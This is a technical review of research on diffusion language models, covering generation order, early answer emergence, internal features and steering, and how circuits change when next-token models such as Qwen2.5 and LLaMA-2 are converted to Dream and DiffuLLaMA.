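A sampler can postpone hard predictions until more tokens are visible. Kim and colleagues compared the usual confidence rule with a margin rule, which picks the position with the largest probability gap between its top two candidates.

Suppose one Sudoku cell has probabilities of 0.50 for a 3 and 0.48 for a 7, while another has 0.45 for a 5 and much less for every other digit. The confidence rule fills the first cell and the margin rule fills the second. If the probabilities were accurate, the confidence rule's choice would be slightly more likely to be correct, so the margin rule probably helps by compensating for errors in the model's estimates.

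The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The harder Sudokus require backtracking or a strategy that was absent from the training puzzles. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues.

| Model | Order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | no information about order | 9.7 | – | 80.3 |
| Next token | good order supplied in training | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |
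| Diffusion | random | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion | confidence | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion | margin | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |

For each type of puzzle, the results in the diffusion rows come from the same weights, so the rise from 7% to 89% on Sudoku is due entirely to the generation order. The diffusion models were also smaller, with 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra, compared with 42 million for the next-token models.

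How well a rule works depends on the puzzles. In *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a model of the same size used the confidence rule to solve every puzzle in another Sudoku collection. Kim and colleagues infer that those puzzles were much easier.

Training can also learn an order. Standard diffusion training masks all positions at the same rate, which makes all orders equally likely. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives each position its own masking schedule. Suppose that by time *t* the process has masked position 1 with probability *t*² and position 2 with probability *t*. Position 1 then tends to be masked later, and because generation runs the process backwards, it reveals position 1 first in two thirds of cases. Training can adjust the schedules to favour easier orders, but these preferences don't depend on the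 tokens revealed so far, so the model couldn't use them to find the easy cells in a particular Sudoku.

### Planning without an order

Ye and colleagues first trained three-layer models on 50,000 examples of a graph task with one wrong path. The next-token model succeeded only when it had to look ahead by no more than one node, while the diffusion model solved every case. Next-token models with up to 1.5 billion parameters still failed, but a fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters succeeded.

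Their explanation is that masking sometimes leaves the later nodes visible, which makes the difficult node easy to predict, and that these easy cases help the model learn harder versions of the same prediction. In support, they found that the diffusion model had a lower loss on a difficult node than the next-token model even when only the tokens to the node's left were visible, so the diffusion model's advantage doesn't come only from having more context.

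They then used Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 97, 38, 3 and 17 and a target of 14, one solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 / 3 = 14. These are the results with four numbers and 85 million parameters:

| Training | Decoding | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | left to right | 45.8% |
| Diffusion | random order | 82.1% |
| Diffusion | confidence | 87.3% |
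| Diffusion, extra weight on hard tokens | confidence | 91.5% |
| Diffusion, extra weight on hard tokens | everything in one pass | 75% |

Filling everything in one pass involves no order, yet it beats the next-token model by 29 points. Most of the advantage here must therefore come from training, unlike on Kim and colleagues' Sudokus. The cause could be the objective or bidirectional attention, since the two models differ in both. With five numbers, the extra passes matter much more. One pass solves 12.7% of problems, full decoding solves 46.6%, and the next-token model solves 5.1%.

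The next-token model's errors suggest that it starts without a workable plan. It got the arithmetic wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of last equations. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11 and 16 × 4 = 64. No correct equation could then reach 87 from 11 and 64, and the model wrote 11 + 64 = 87.

### What order do models choose in text?

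*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two measures of how closely a diffusion model follows left-to-right order. Local AR-ness is the share of steps that continue a run of consecutive positions. Global AR-ness is the share of steps that fill one of the leftmost remaining masks. If a model fills four positions in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, three of its four steps fill the leftmost mask, but only the step from 1 to 2 continues a run.

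Under the confidence rule, DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code, had a strong left-to-right bias. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, which makes less likely tokens more common, also made the generation order more varied.

Hou and Kwok compared LLaDA with SDAR, a model of the same size that its developers converted from an autoregressive one. SDAR trained to write blocks from left to right, using diffusion only within each block. Both models solved the HumanEval programming tasks in blocks of 32 tokens, filling one position per step:

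| | SDAR | LLaDA | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step *s* fills position *s* | 39% | 27% | 3% |
| Step *s* fills a position within two places of *s* | 75% | 70% | 15% |

(The figures for random order follow from the block size.)

LLaDA therefore tends to generate text in something close to left-to-right order, even though its training favors no particular order. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) also describes LLaDA's order as mostly left-to-right, with reversals of one or two tokens. It attributes this to the confidence rule, which picks the tokens that are easiest to predict, and these are usually the ones right after the visible text.

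Forcing strict left-to-right order raised SDAR's HumanEval score by 1.9 points over the best flexible rule and lowered LLaDA's by 4.2. Hou and Kwok attribute the difference to SDAR's autoregressive starting weights and to its block training, which provides more left-to-right contexts. With 32-token blocks, the chance that the exact left-to-right context appears in training is about 3% at the first position of a block, 0.1% at the second, and still tiny in the middle.

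The contexts seen in training can't be the full explanation, because Kim and colleagues' diffusion model did best from left to right without them. SDAR also differs from LLaDA in starting weights and block training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Dream started from autoregressive weights but trained with masks across the whole text, so if the starting weights determined the order, it should be more left-to-right than LLaDA. *Lost in Diffusion* reports the opposite, but it attributes the contrast largely to how each model was decoded. It is therefore unclear whether converted models prefer left-to-right order more than native ones do.

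### When does the right answer appear?

Because a diffusion model predicts every position at every step, researchers can check when the correct answer first becomes its top candidate. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports this for LLaDA on GSM8K maths problems with 256-token solutions. The table shows how often the correct answer had become the top candidate by a given point in decoding.

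| Decoding | After a quarter of the steps | After half |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Confidence, blocks of 32, with "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The 97% figure highlighted in the abstract comes from random order, which solved 63.8% of the problems with 128-token solutions, compared with 71.3% for the confidence rule. In the usual setup, LLaDA favoured the correct answer by the halfway point in only about a quarter of cases.

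The marker "Answer:" shows where the answer belongs without revealing what it is. Its large effect suggests that LLaDA often lacks a visible guess because the answer's position hasn't been settled yet. Random order may help in the same way, by revealing words near the answer early.

Li and colleagues also counted only runs that ended with the correct answer, which inflates the figures for random order. A one-token answer has a 50% chance of being filled in the first half of the steps. LLaDA can't revise it afterwards, so a run that fills it wrongly probably isn't counted. About 50% of the counted runs would therefore have the correct answer by halfway even if LLaDA never predicted it early. The reported 97% is much higher, but it also includes answers that became the top candidate and then lost that place.

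A test that acts on the early guesses provides better evidence. Li and colleagues' method, Prophet, fills all the remaining masks at once when the average gap between the top two candidates at the answer positions is large enough. On GSM8K, it used about 160 of the 256 steps and scored 77.9%, versus 77.1% with full decoding, so roughly the last 40% of steps were mostly unnecessary for getting the answer right. Prophet saved far fewer steps on HumanEval, where the answer is a whole program.

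*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that LLaDA generally became confident in its answer to a maths problem sooner when that answer was correct. If the answer settles while parts of the solution are still masked, the finished text may not show the order in which the model worked out the solution.

### Does a free order harm reasoning?

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, argue that it can. They tested LLaDA, a later version of LLaDA and Dream on maths and programming, using either strict left-to-right order or the confidence rule within blocks of 32. Their measure was Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled solutions are correct, the estimate is

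$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. With one attempt, the flexible order was competitive and often better. As *k* grew, strict left-to-right order pulled ahead. With 1,024 attempts per problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the HumanEval tasks only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in flexible order. Larger blocks, which allow more freedom, also lowered the score at 8, 32 and 128 attempts.

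Pass@k depends on how varied a model's attempts are as well as on its skill. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for any *k*, while a model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight. Ni and colleagues care about variety because reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it.

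Ni and colleagues trace the lost variety to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which often determine where an argument goes next. Under the confidence rule, the model tends to skip these words and fill them in later, when the text after them leaves few options. They measured this as a drop in entropy, the uncertainty in the model's prediction.

Lower entropy at these words doesn't by itself mean less variety overall. If *C* is the connecting word and *R* is the text that follows, then

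$$H(C) + H(R \mid C) = H(R) + H(C \mid R)$$

If seeing *R* makes a word more predictable, then *R* was less predictable without that word, and the two effects balance. The loss of variety must therefore come from errors in the model's predictions or from the sampling method. Ni and colleagues' main results used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. Gong and colleagues found that a higher temperature raised DiffuCoder's Pass@10.

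A free order can also hurt when the model gets only one attempt. With 128-token solutions, Li and colleagues measured LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K at different block lengths:

| Block length | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 67.1% | 68.7% | 71.3% | 59.9% | 33.1% |

The wider choice of positions is a more likely cause of the drop than filling too many tokens in parallel, which they blame, because the model apparently filled one token per step at every block length. LLaDA seems to benefit from some choice over which position to fill next, but choosing freely across the whole answer hurts it, at least under the confidence rule.

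Reinforcement learning has worked both with and without a fixed left-to-right order. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA using only left-to-right order and reached 89.1% on GSM8K, and the model could still fill in several tokens at once afterwards. Gong and colleagues trained DiffuCoder without restricting the order. Its score on a set of coding tests rose by 4.4%, and it generated tokens in a less left-to-right order than before. Left-to-right training can therefore give good results, but it may not be necessary.

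The results on puzzles and on text are compatible. The easiest Sudoku cell can be anywhere in the grid, whereas people usually write maths solutions so that each step follows from the ones before it.

### Evidence from inside the models

Losses, filling orders and early answers are behavioural evidence. They show what a model predicts, but not which heads or layers produce the prediction. Very little research on generation order has studied the model's internals.

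One exception uses attention to choose the order. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) ranked LLaDA's masked positions by how tokens depend on one another in the model's attention patterns. On a set of competition maths problems, this order beat the confidence rule by 28.5% to 19.9% with 128-token answers and by 32.7% to 16.1% with 512-token answers. LLaDA's attention may therefore contain information about a good order that its confidence doesn't reflect. The attention-based order may also have helped just by avoiding a bad one, since the confidence rule can do very badly when it has many positions to choose from.

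Goel and colleagues present Dream's recency bias as internal evidence to complement the measures of filling order, but similarity between neighbouring vectors doesn't show which position the model will fill next.

None of these experiments tests whether a guess at a distant mask shapes the words before it. A researcher could adapt the rhyme experiments by replacing the vector at LLaDA's masked answer position with one from a problem with a different answer. If LLaDA plans towards its guess, its predictions for the earlier steps of the solution should change to fit the new answer. The researcher would have to repeat the replacement at every denoising step, because LLaDA recomputes the vector each time.

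## What changes inside a diffusion model as the text fills in?

LLaDA receives no step number as input and keeps only its filled-in tokens between denoising steps, so its internal states change only as more tokens become visible. Small diffusion models still estimate how much of the text is masked. In larger ones, features for topic, sentiment and style appear at different steps, and the vectors at each position keep changing after its token is filled in.

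### Why the model doesn't need the noise level

Suppose that masking at rate *t* has hidden *k* of a text's *n* tokens. The probability of this exact pattern of masks is *t^k*(1 − *t*)^(*n*−*k*), whatever the hidden words are. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a complete text *x* given its masked copy *x_t* is

$$p(x \mid x_t, t) = \frac{p(x)\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k}} = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')}$$

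where *x′* runs over all texts that agree with the visible tokens. The masking rate cancels, so "France" is equally probable in "Paris is the capital of ?" at any value of *t*.

SEDD learns the ratio between the probability of a text with a given word in a gap and the probability of the same text with a mask there. Ou and colleagues showed that this ratio equals the word's probability given the visible tokens, multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*. The multiplier is known in advance, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

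Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* that the best predictor also doesn't depend on how the loss weights different masking rates, as long as every possible number of masks gets some weight.

These results describe a perfect model, but real models also seem to lose little without *t*. Zheng and colleagues trained models with and without it, and the two versions performed similarly. One reason may be that a model can estimate *t* from the number of masks in the text. For a text of 1,024 tokens, this estimate has a standard deviation of at most 0.016.

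A model that doesn't take *t* as an input also gives the same output whenever the text is the same. If no token changed in one step, the developer can therefore skip the network in the next step and reuse its last output. Ou and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 906 passes through the network when generating 1,024 tokens in 4,096 steps.

The argument depends on every visible token being correct. In DiffusionGemma, which uses random tokens as noise, a visible token is more likely to be wrong at a high noise level, so the noise level doesn't cancel and could help the model determine which tokens to rely on.

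### Small models estimate the share of masks anyway

Catruna and Radoi tested whether their small diffusion models represent the share of masked tokens. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from the residual stream at a single position. At the input, the probe's R² was about 0, no better than always guessing the average. After the first attention layer, R² was between 0.82 and 0.91 in all six models, at both masked and visible positions.

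One layer is enough for this, since a head that spreads its attention evenly can measure the share of masks.

Catruna and Radoi next tested whether the share of masked words affects predictions. They kept the words near a masked position fixed and masked additional words farther away. The entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, equivalent to a 34% to 57% increase in the number of equally likely candidates. This increase alone doesn't show that the models use their estimate of the share, because the extra masks also hide words that might have helped.

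Patching gives better evidence. The researchers took the component of the vector that represents the share of masks from a heavily masked run and inserted it at the same position in a lightly masked one. This raised the entropy in all six models and closed 13% to 88% of the gap between the two runs, averaging about 40%. A change of the same size in a random direction had little effect.

Catruna and Radoi expected only partial recovery because they changed the vector at just one position after the first layer, so later attention layers could still get information about the true share of masks from the other positions. Part of the gap may also come from the hidden words, which would limit recovery even if they patched every position.

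The models' use of this estimate is consistent with the theory, because a model can compute the share of masks from the visible text without receiving *t*. A perfect model would derive its uncertainty from the words themselves, but a small model may use the number of masks as a rough guide to how much evidence the text provides.

No one seems to have run the same test on LLaDA. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing LLaDA's first attention block did far more damage than removing most others. That block also helps combine subjects with relations, so the damage doesn't show that LLaDA measures masking there.

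### How far the vectors move in one step

Zhong and colleagues also ran LLaDA on ten maths problems and compared its final-layer vectors at consecutive steps. The average cosine similarity stayed between roughly 0.96 and 0.99, so most of the final state carries over from one step to the next.

An average this high can hide large changes at a few positions. LLaDA generated 128 tokens in 64 steps, two per step. If the vectors at the two positions filled in a step turned by 90 degrees and the other 126 didn't move, the average would still be 0.98.

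Zhong and colleagues then added a connection that lets the first layer attend to the final vectors from the previous step, which LLaDA normally discards. With 256-token answers and one step per token, LLaDA's score on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 80.1% when they trained only the new connection, and to 83.5% when they also trained the model. On Countdown with 128-token answers, training only the connection made almost no difference (23.4% to 23.1%), while training both raised the score to 38.3%. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from the extra training rather than from access to the previous step's vectors.

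### Features at masked and visible positions

To train a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model, a researcher first has to decide which token positions to take activation vectors from. A vector at a visible position represents a known word in context, while one at a masked position contains the model's developing prediction of the missing word.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of position in Dream and LLaDA. They masked each text at a random rate, so the training data ranged from almost complete to almost empty texts. They also trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and was trained on a single layer, with six layers covered per model.

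To test how well the features were understood, a language model described each one from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. Accuracy varied widely, from 93% for a feature that responds to the Internet of Things to only 29% for one described as responding to the letter "e".

They then replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the change in loss:

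$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

Replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction from a small number of features usually raises the loss in next-token models, because the reconstruction leaves out information. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it lowered the loss. Dream started from Qwen2.5, where this effect was absent or much weaker, so the effect probably arose during the conversion to a diffusion model. The cause is unclear, but the reconstruction may remove detail that interferes with predictions at masked positions.

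An accurate reconstruction should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a large drop in loss is as much a sign of distortion as a large rise. The change in loss generally moved towards zero as Wang and colleagues allowed more features.

The features also mostly persisted through instruction tuning. An autoencoder trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained directly on the tuned model, except at the deepest layer tested.

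### Steering at every step

In a diffusion model, a researcher can add a feature's direction to the residual stream again at each denoising step. Wang and colleagues did this for 30 steps, at every position in Dream and only at masked positions in LLaDA. Their score adds the increase in the intended concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, so a method loses points if it makes the text less fluent. These are the scores for Dream and Qwen2.5:

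| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, features from visible positions | Dream, features from masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Steering worked better in Dream than in Qwen2.5 at most layers, but the paper's claim that scores are typically 2 to 10 times higher in deep layers doesn't hold at layer 23. The gap at layer 27 is large partly because steering barely works in Qwen2.5 there. Dream also receives the same steering 30 times at every position, so the total strength of the steering may matter more than the quality of the features.

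Perplexity is a poor guide to LLaDA's fluency. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made the model repeat itself, which lowered the perplexity without improving the text.

### Topic, sentiment and style form at different times

Adjusting a feature by the same amount at every step makes sense only if the feature matters equally throughout generation. Zhou and colleagues measured when features for topic, sentiment and style became more active as the model generated text. In the deepest MDLM layer they studied, topic features made half of their total increase within 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%.

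In LLaDA's deepest layer, about 72% of the rise in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the steps, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all three rose only in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this late timing from the autoregressive model whose weights it started with. But the cause remains uncertain, because Dream was the only converted model they tested and they ran it for 256 steps, compared with 64 for LLaDA.

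They used these timings to steer each attribute most strongly while its features were forming. Averaged over the three attributes in MDLM, this gave almost the same control as constant steering (89.1% versus 89.5% classifier confidence). It also raised perplexity much less, from 46 without steering to 60, whereas constant steering raised it to 86.

Across all the models, the timed method gave better text in 82% of comparisons where control was equal. Where text quality was equal, it gave stronger control in only 47%, perhaps because both methods had often reached the same maximum level of control. Timing therefore seems to reduce the damage steering does to the text more than it increases control.

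Zhou and colleagues also argue that the loss shapes the features themselves. Although MDLM and SEDD share an architecture, MDLM's features had an average similarity of only 0.08 to SEDD's, compared with 0.23 to Dream's. However, Zheng and colleagues show that the masked version of SEDD has an objective equivalent to that of simplified masked diffusion, which complicates this explanation. Equivalent losses can still lead training to different solutions, but so can different random starting weights. Several training runs with each loss would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the starting weights.

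### How the filling order changes the features

Wang and colleagues compared three filling orders in Dream on 800 GSM8K problems, filling one token per step. Dream solved 8% of the problems with random order, 56% with the margin rule, and 59% when it filled the lowest-entropy position first.

At each position, they compared the most active features with those from the previous step. If *A* and *B* are the two sets, their similarity is

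$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of ten features that share eight have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.

When positions were filled in random order, the features changed little between steps. With the other two orders, the features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled. After Dream filled a position, the features there kept changing in the deep layers. The most active feature was mostly stable under all three orders, so most of the changes were among weaker features.

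This later change depends on bidirectional attention, so a next-token model can't show it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help design better filling orders, but they didn't use the features to choose an order. The link to accuracy is also weak because it rests on only three orders. Random order produced mostly wrong solutions, so the calmer features could be a result of poor text rather than its cause. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions produced under the same ordering rule would be a better test.

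### Explaining more than one forward pass

Most interpretability tools examine a single forward pass, so they still work on any one step of LLaDA. But researchers have to specify the step as well as the layer and position, since attention sinks can move between steps and the effect of restoring a fact can depend on when they restore it. LLaDA's internal states depend on the partly filled text, not on the step number itself, so they are identical if two runs reach the same text at different steps.

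If researchers replace a head's output with its average over more heavily masked texts, they may also change the model's estimate of the share of masks. The texts used for the average should be masked in the same way as the texts being tested. Similarly, a probe trained with half the words masked may not work near the start or end of generation.

Researchers could also use features that account for time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier methods that train a separate autoencoder for each step, reuse one trained on a single step, or train a shared one that takes the step as an input. Its own method learns from whole runs, so that each feature has a time course.

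LLaDA generates text in a series of passes, and the output of each pass is readable text that becomes the input to the next, so a researcher can explain a run one pass at a time. The explanation must include the rule that chose which tokens to keep, because those tokens determine what the next pass computes.

DiffusionGemma is harder to divide up, because it also passes on a vector for each position, built from the probabilities of all the candidate words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable state. Over 48 steps, that chain was up to 28.6 times as long as in the matching Gemma 4 model if they treated these vectors as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they treated them as readable.

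Engels and colleagues simplified each vector by keeping only its eight most probable words, and DiffusionGemma performed as well as before on their benchmarks. Even with readable states, the computation is difficult to explain because any word in the block can change at every step and the model can spread one piece of reasoning over several passes.

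## Which circuits survive when a next-token model is converted?

DiffusionGemma, Dream and DiffuLLaMA began as next-token models, so some of the computation in each denoising step may date from before their conversion. In Dream and DiffuLLaMA, the circuit for a task with a one-word answer stays in the upper half of the network, while circuits for longer answers shift towards the first few layers. It is much less clear how many individual connections survive, because the count changes with the test prompts and the number of denoising steps. Other conversions freeze most of the original weights. The resulting models mostly answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but are much worse at maths and programming.

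### How a conversion works

To convert a next-token model (the parent), a developer removes its causal mask and continues training it on masked text. Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, used this method to turn GPT-2 into DiffuGPT and LLaMA-2 into DiffuLLaMA. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, turned Qwen2.5 into Dream by training it on 580 billion tokens of public text, maths and code. LLaDA, trained from scratch, used about four times as many tokens, but Qwen2.5 had already trained on 18 trillion before its conversion.

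Removing the causal mask exposes each position to keys from later positions, which the model never learned to handle. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the mask gradually, letting each position attend to a growing random selection of later ones. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) argues that this gives the model incomplete and potentially misleading context. Many other developers remove the whole mask at once. *PreDiff-LM* keeps it on the prompt, which lowered perplexity from 34.1 to 28.7 in a matched comparison. Some of the performance lost in conversion therefore seems to come from disrupting how the parent model processes its prompt.

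Dream and DiffuLLaMA keep the parent's one-position shift. If *h* is the final vector at a position and *W* is the output matrix, their loss for a masked token at position *i* is

$$-\log \operatorname{softmax}(W h_{i-1})_{x_i}$$

before any weighting. LLaDA uses *h_i* instead. The mask stays in the input at position *i*, and position *i* − 1 can attend to it and to all the text after it.

The shift preserves more of the parent's computation when position *i* − 1 contains a real word, which happens with probability 1 − *t* at masking rate *t*. Averaged evenly over all rates, the model makes half of its predictions at a real word, as the parent did, and half at another mask, which was never part of the parent's input. Ye and colleagues also gave extra weight to masked tokens with visible words nearby, so predictions made at real words carry more than half of the total weight in Dream's training.

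*TESS 2* (2025), which describes another converted diffusion model, reports that the shift speeds up convergence. But the shift isn't essential, since *BYOD* converts four models without it and with very little training.

### Tracing one task through both models

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits in Qwen2.5 and Dream, and in LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA. They used four tasks:

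| Task | Example | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names (indirect object identification) | John and Mary went out, and John gave a toy to … | 1 |
| Years (greater-than) | A film from 1975 became popular in … | 2 |
| Infilling | The chef chopped the … and added them to the soup | 3 or 4 |
| Countdown | Make 24 from 4, 6 and 8: 6 × (8 − 4) | 12 or 13 |

They sorted the tasks by whether the text after a token reduces a diffusion model's uncertainty about it. With *H* for the entropy of the prediction, the measure is

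$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The first term uses only the text to the left of the token, and the second uses the text on both sides. Infilling and Countdown had positive values, so Kong and colleagues call them global tasks. A Countdown answer comes at the end of the text, but its first numbers and operators have to fit the later ones. The researchers call the names and years tasks causal because the model can answer from the text before the gap. Dream and LLaDA produced the same grouping.

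In this analysis, an edge is the route from one component's output to another component's input. Researchers can separate these routes because the residual stream is a sum. To score the edges, Kong and colleagues paired each prompt with a version that had a different correct answer, for example by changing the names or the year. The score of the edge from component *u* to component *v* is approximately

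$$a_{u \to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top g_v$$

Here *z_u* and *z′_u* are the outputs of *u* on the two prompts. The gradient *g_v* measures how sensitive the answer is to the input of *v*, averaged over several blends of the two prompts. The score estimates how much the answer would change if only that edge carried the signal from the altered prompt. For the diffusion models, both prompts had masks in the same places, so only the visible words differed.

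Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 edges with the largest absolute scores in each model. Qwen2.5 has over 900,000 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about one edge.

They also calculated a centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by the total attribution *A_l* in each layer:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

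A lower number means that more of the attribution is near the input.

### Shared edges and depth

The paper reports overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two sets. For two sets of 1,000 edges, an overlap of *J* means 2,000*J*/(1 + *J*) shared edges. The overlap of 0.193 on names therefore corresponds to 324 shared edges, and the 0.008 on Countdown to 16. The table gives the counts for both pairs and the centre of gravity before and after conversion.

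| Task | Shared edges, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Shared edges, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Centre of gravity, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Centre of gravity, LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Years | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Infilling | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Countdown | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that a converted model keeps more of its parent's circuits on causal tasks than on global ones, where it reorganises them more. Dream's and Qwen2.5's circuits for Countdown share only 16 edges, but that is far more than expected by chance, so Dream kept some of Qwen2.5's circuit there too.

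Removing the shared edges cut accuracy on the name task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. But an edge in the top 1,000 of both models probably has a higher score than an edge in the top 1,000 of only one. The shared edges may therefore matter because they have high scores, whether or not the converted model inherited them. A fairer control would remove unshared edges with equally high scores.

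In another ablation, Kong and colleagues tested a converted model on Countdown. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2% when they set the highest-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 to zero, but only to 89.4% when they removed random or later components instead. The converted model evidently needs these early components, but the experiment didn't test whether the parent needs its own early components just as much. The starting score is also puzzling, because it matches neither the models' scores on the full Countdown set (47.7% for Dream and 32.2% for DiffuLLaMA) nor the 100% expected on problems chosen because both models had solved them.

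### Does the type of task explain the difference?

The edge counts don't separate causal tasks from global ones. Qwen2.5 and Dream share more edges on infilling, a global task, than on names, a causal one. The overlap between each model's 100 most important components doesn't separate the two types either. Qwen2.5 and Dream share 19 of these components on names and 68 on years, which are both causal tasks, and 17 on Countdown and 60 on infilling, which are both global. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA share between 15 and 22 on every task.

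The number of shared edges also depends heavily on the test. When Kong and colleagues changed the correct answer on the name task to the other name in the same prompt, the parent and converted model shared 561 edges, more than in any result in the table. On the year task, increasing Dream's denoising steps from two to four lowered the count from 450 to 288, with both models' weights unchanged.

The published lists of each model's 30 strongest edges also appear to conflict with the reported overlap scores. On names, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA share 20 of these edges, and Qwen2.5 and Dream share 3. On Countdown, the first pair shares 3 and the second shares 12. Since LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA share 20 of their top 30 edges on names, they must share at least 20 of their top 50, an overlap of at least 0.25. But the highest overlap that Kong and colleagues report for this pair on names, at any size from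 50 to 1,000 edges, is 0.123. Unless the lists rank edges differently, one of the two sets of results must be wrong.

The depth results support the conclusion better. In both pairs, the centre of gravity moved slightly later on names, four to six layers earlier on years, and nine to twelve layers earlier on infilling and Countdown. Resampling the prompts changed the estimates for names, infilling and Countdown by less than a layer. These results look more like a range, with years in the middle, than two distinct types.

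Even the depth result for infilling depends on the number of denoising steps. Dream's centre of gravity was 3.8 with three steps but about 10.6 with two or four, only three layers earlier than in Qwen2.5. The shift on the years task was larger than that at every number of steps tested. With two or four steps, therefore, Countdown is the only task that clearly differs from the causal tasks in this pair of models.

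Answer length could explain the depth results just as well as task type does. In both pairs, the centre of gravity moved further towards the input as the answer got longer. On the names task, the one-position shift lets Dream predict the answer at the visible word "to", as Qwen2.5 does. The text to the left is the same for both models, and Dream's input adds only a single mask at the end.

On Countdown, Dream starts with 12 masks and predicts 11 of the 12 tokens at the position of another mask. Attention has to bring the problem's numbers to each mask before later layers can use them. This could add work in the early layers even if the task required no planning. Answer length can't be the full explanation, because the infilling answer was the same length regardless of the number of steps.

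Two further tests would help separate the explanations. In the first, the model would fill a one-token gap that it can only work out from a clue to the right of the gap. In the second, it would copy a long answer from the prompt. If task type matters most, the circuit should shift towards the input more in the first test than in the second. If answer length matters most, it should shift more in the second.

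### Problems that both models solved

Kong and colleagues analysed 500 examples per task for each pair of models, using only examples that both answered correctly. This avoids comparing a successful computation with a failed one, but excludes cases where conversion changed the result.

| Task | Full set | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 700 | 95.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
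| Years | 700 | 96.2% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Infilling | 1,000 | 63.2% | 75.3% | 51.3% |
| Countdown | 2,500 | 23.6% | 47.7% | 20.3% |

The selection matters little for names and years, where both models solve most examples. On Countdown, it excludes about 57% of the problems that Dream solved. Dream may solve the excluded problems with a circuit that Qwen2.5 lacks, or it may use the same circuit as on the shared problems, but more reliably. Ye and colleagues found a similar advantage in their own version of Countdown, where Dream scored 16.0, LLaDA 13.2 and Qwen2.5 6.2, so conversion probably explains why Dream solves the additional problems.

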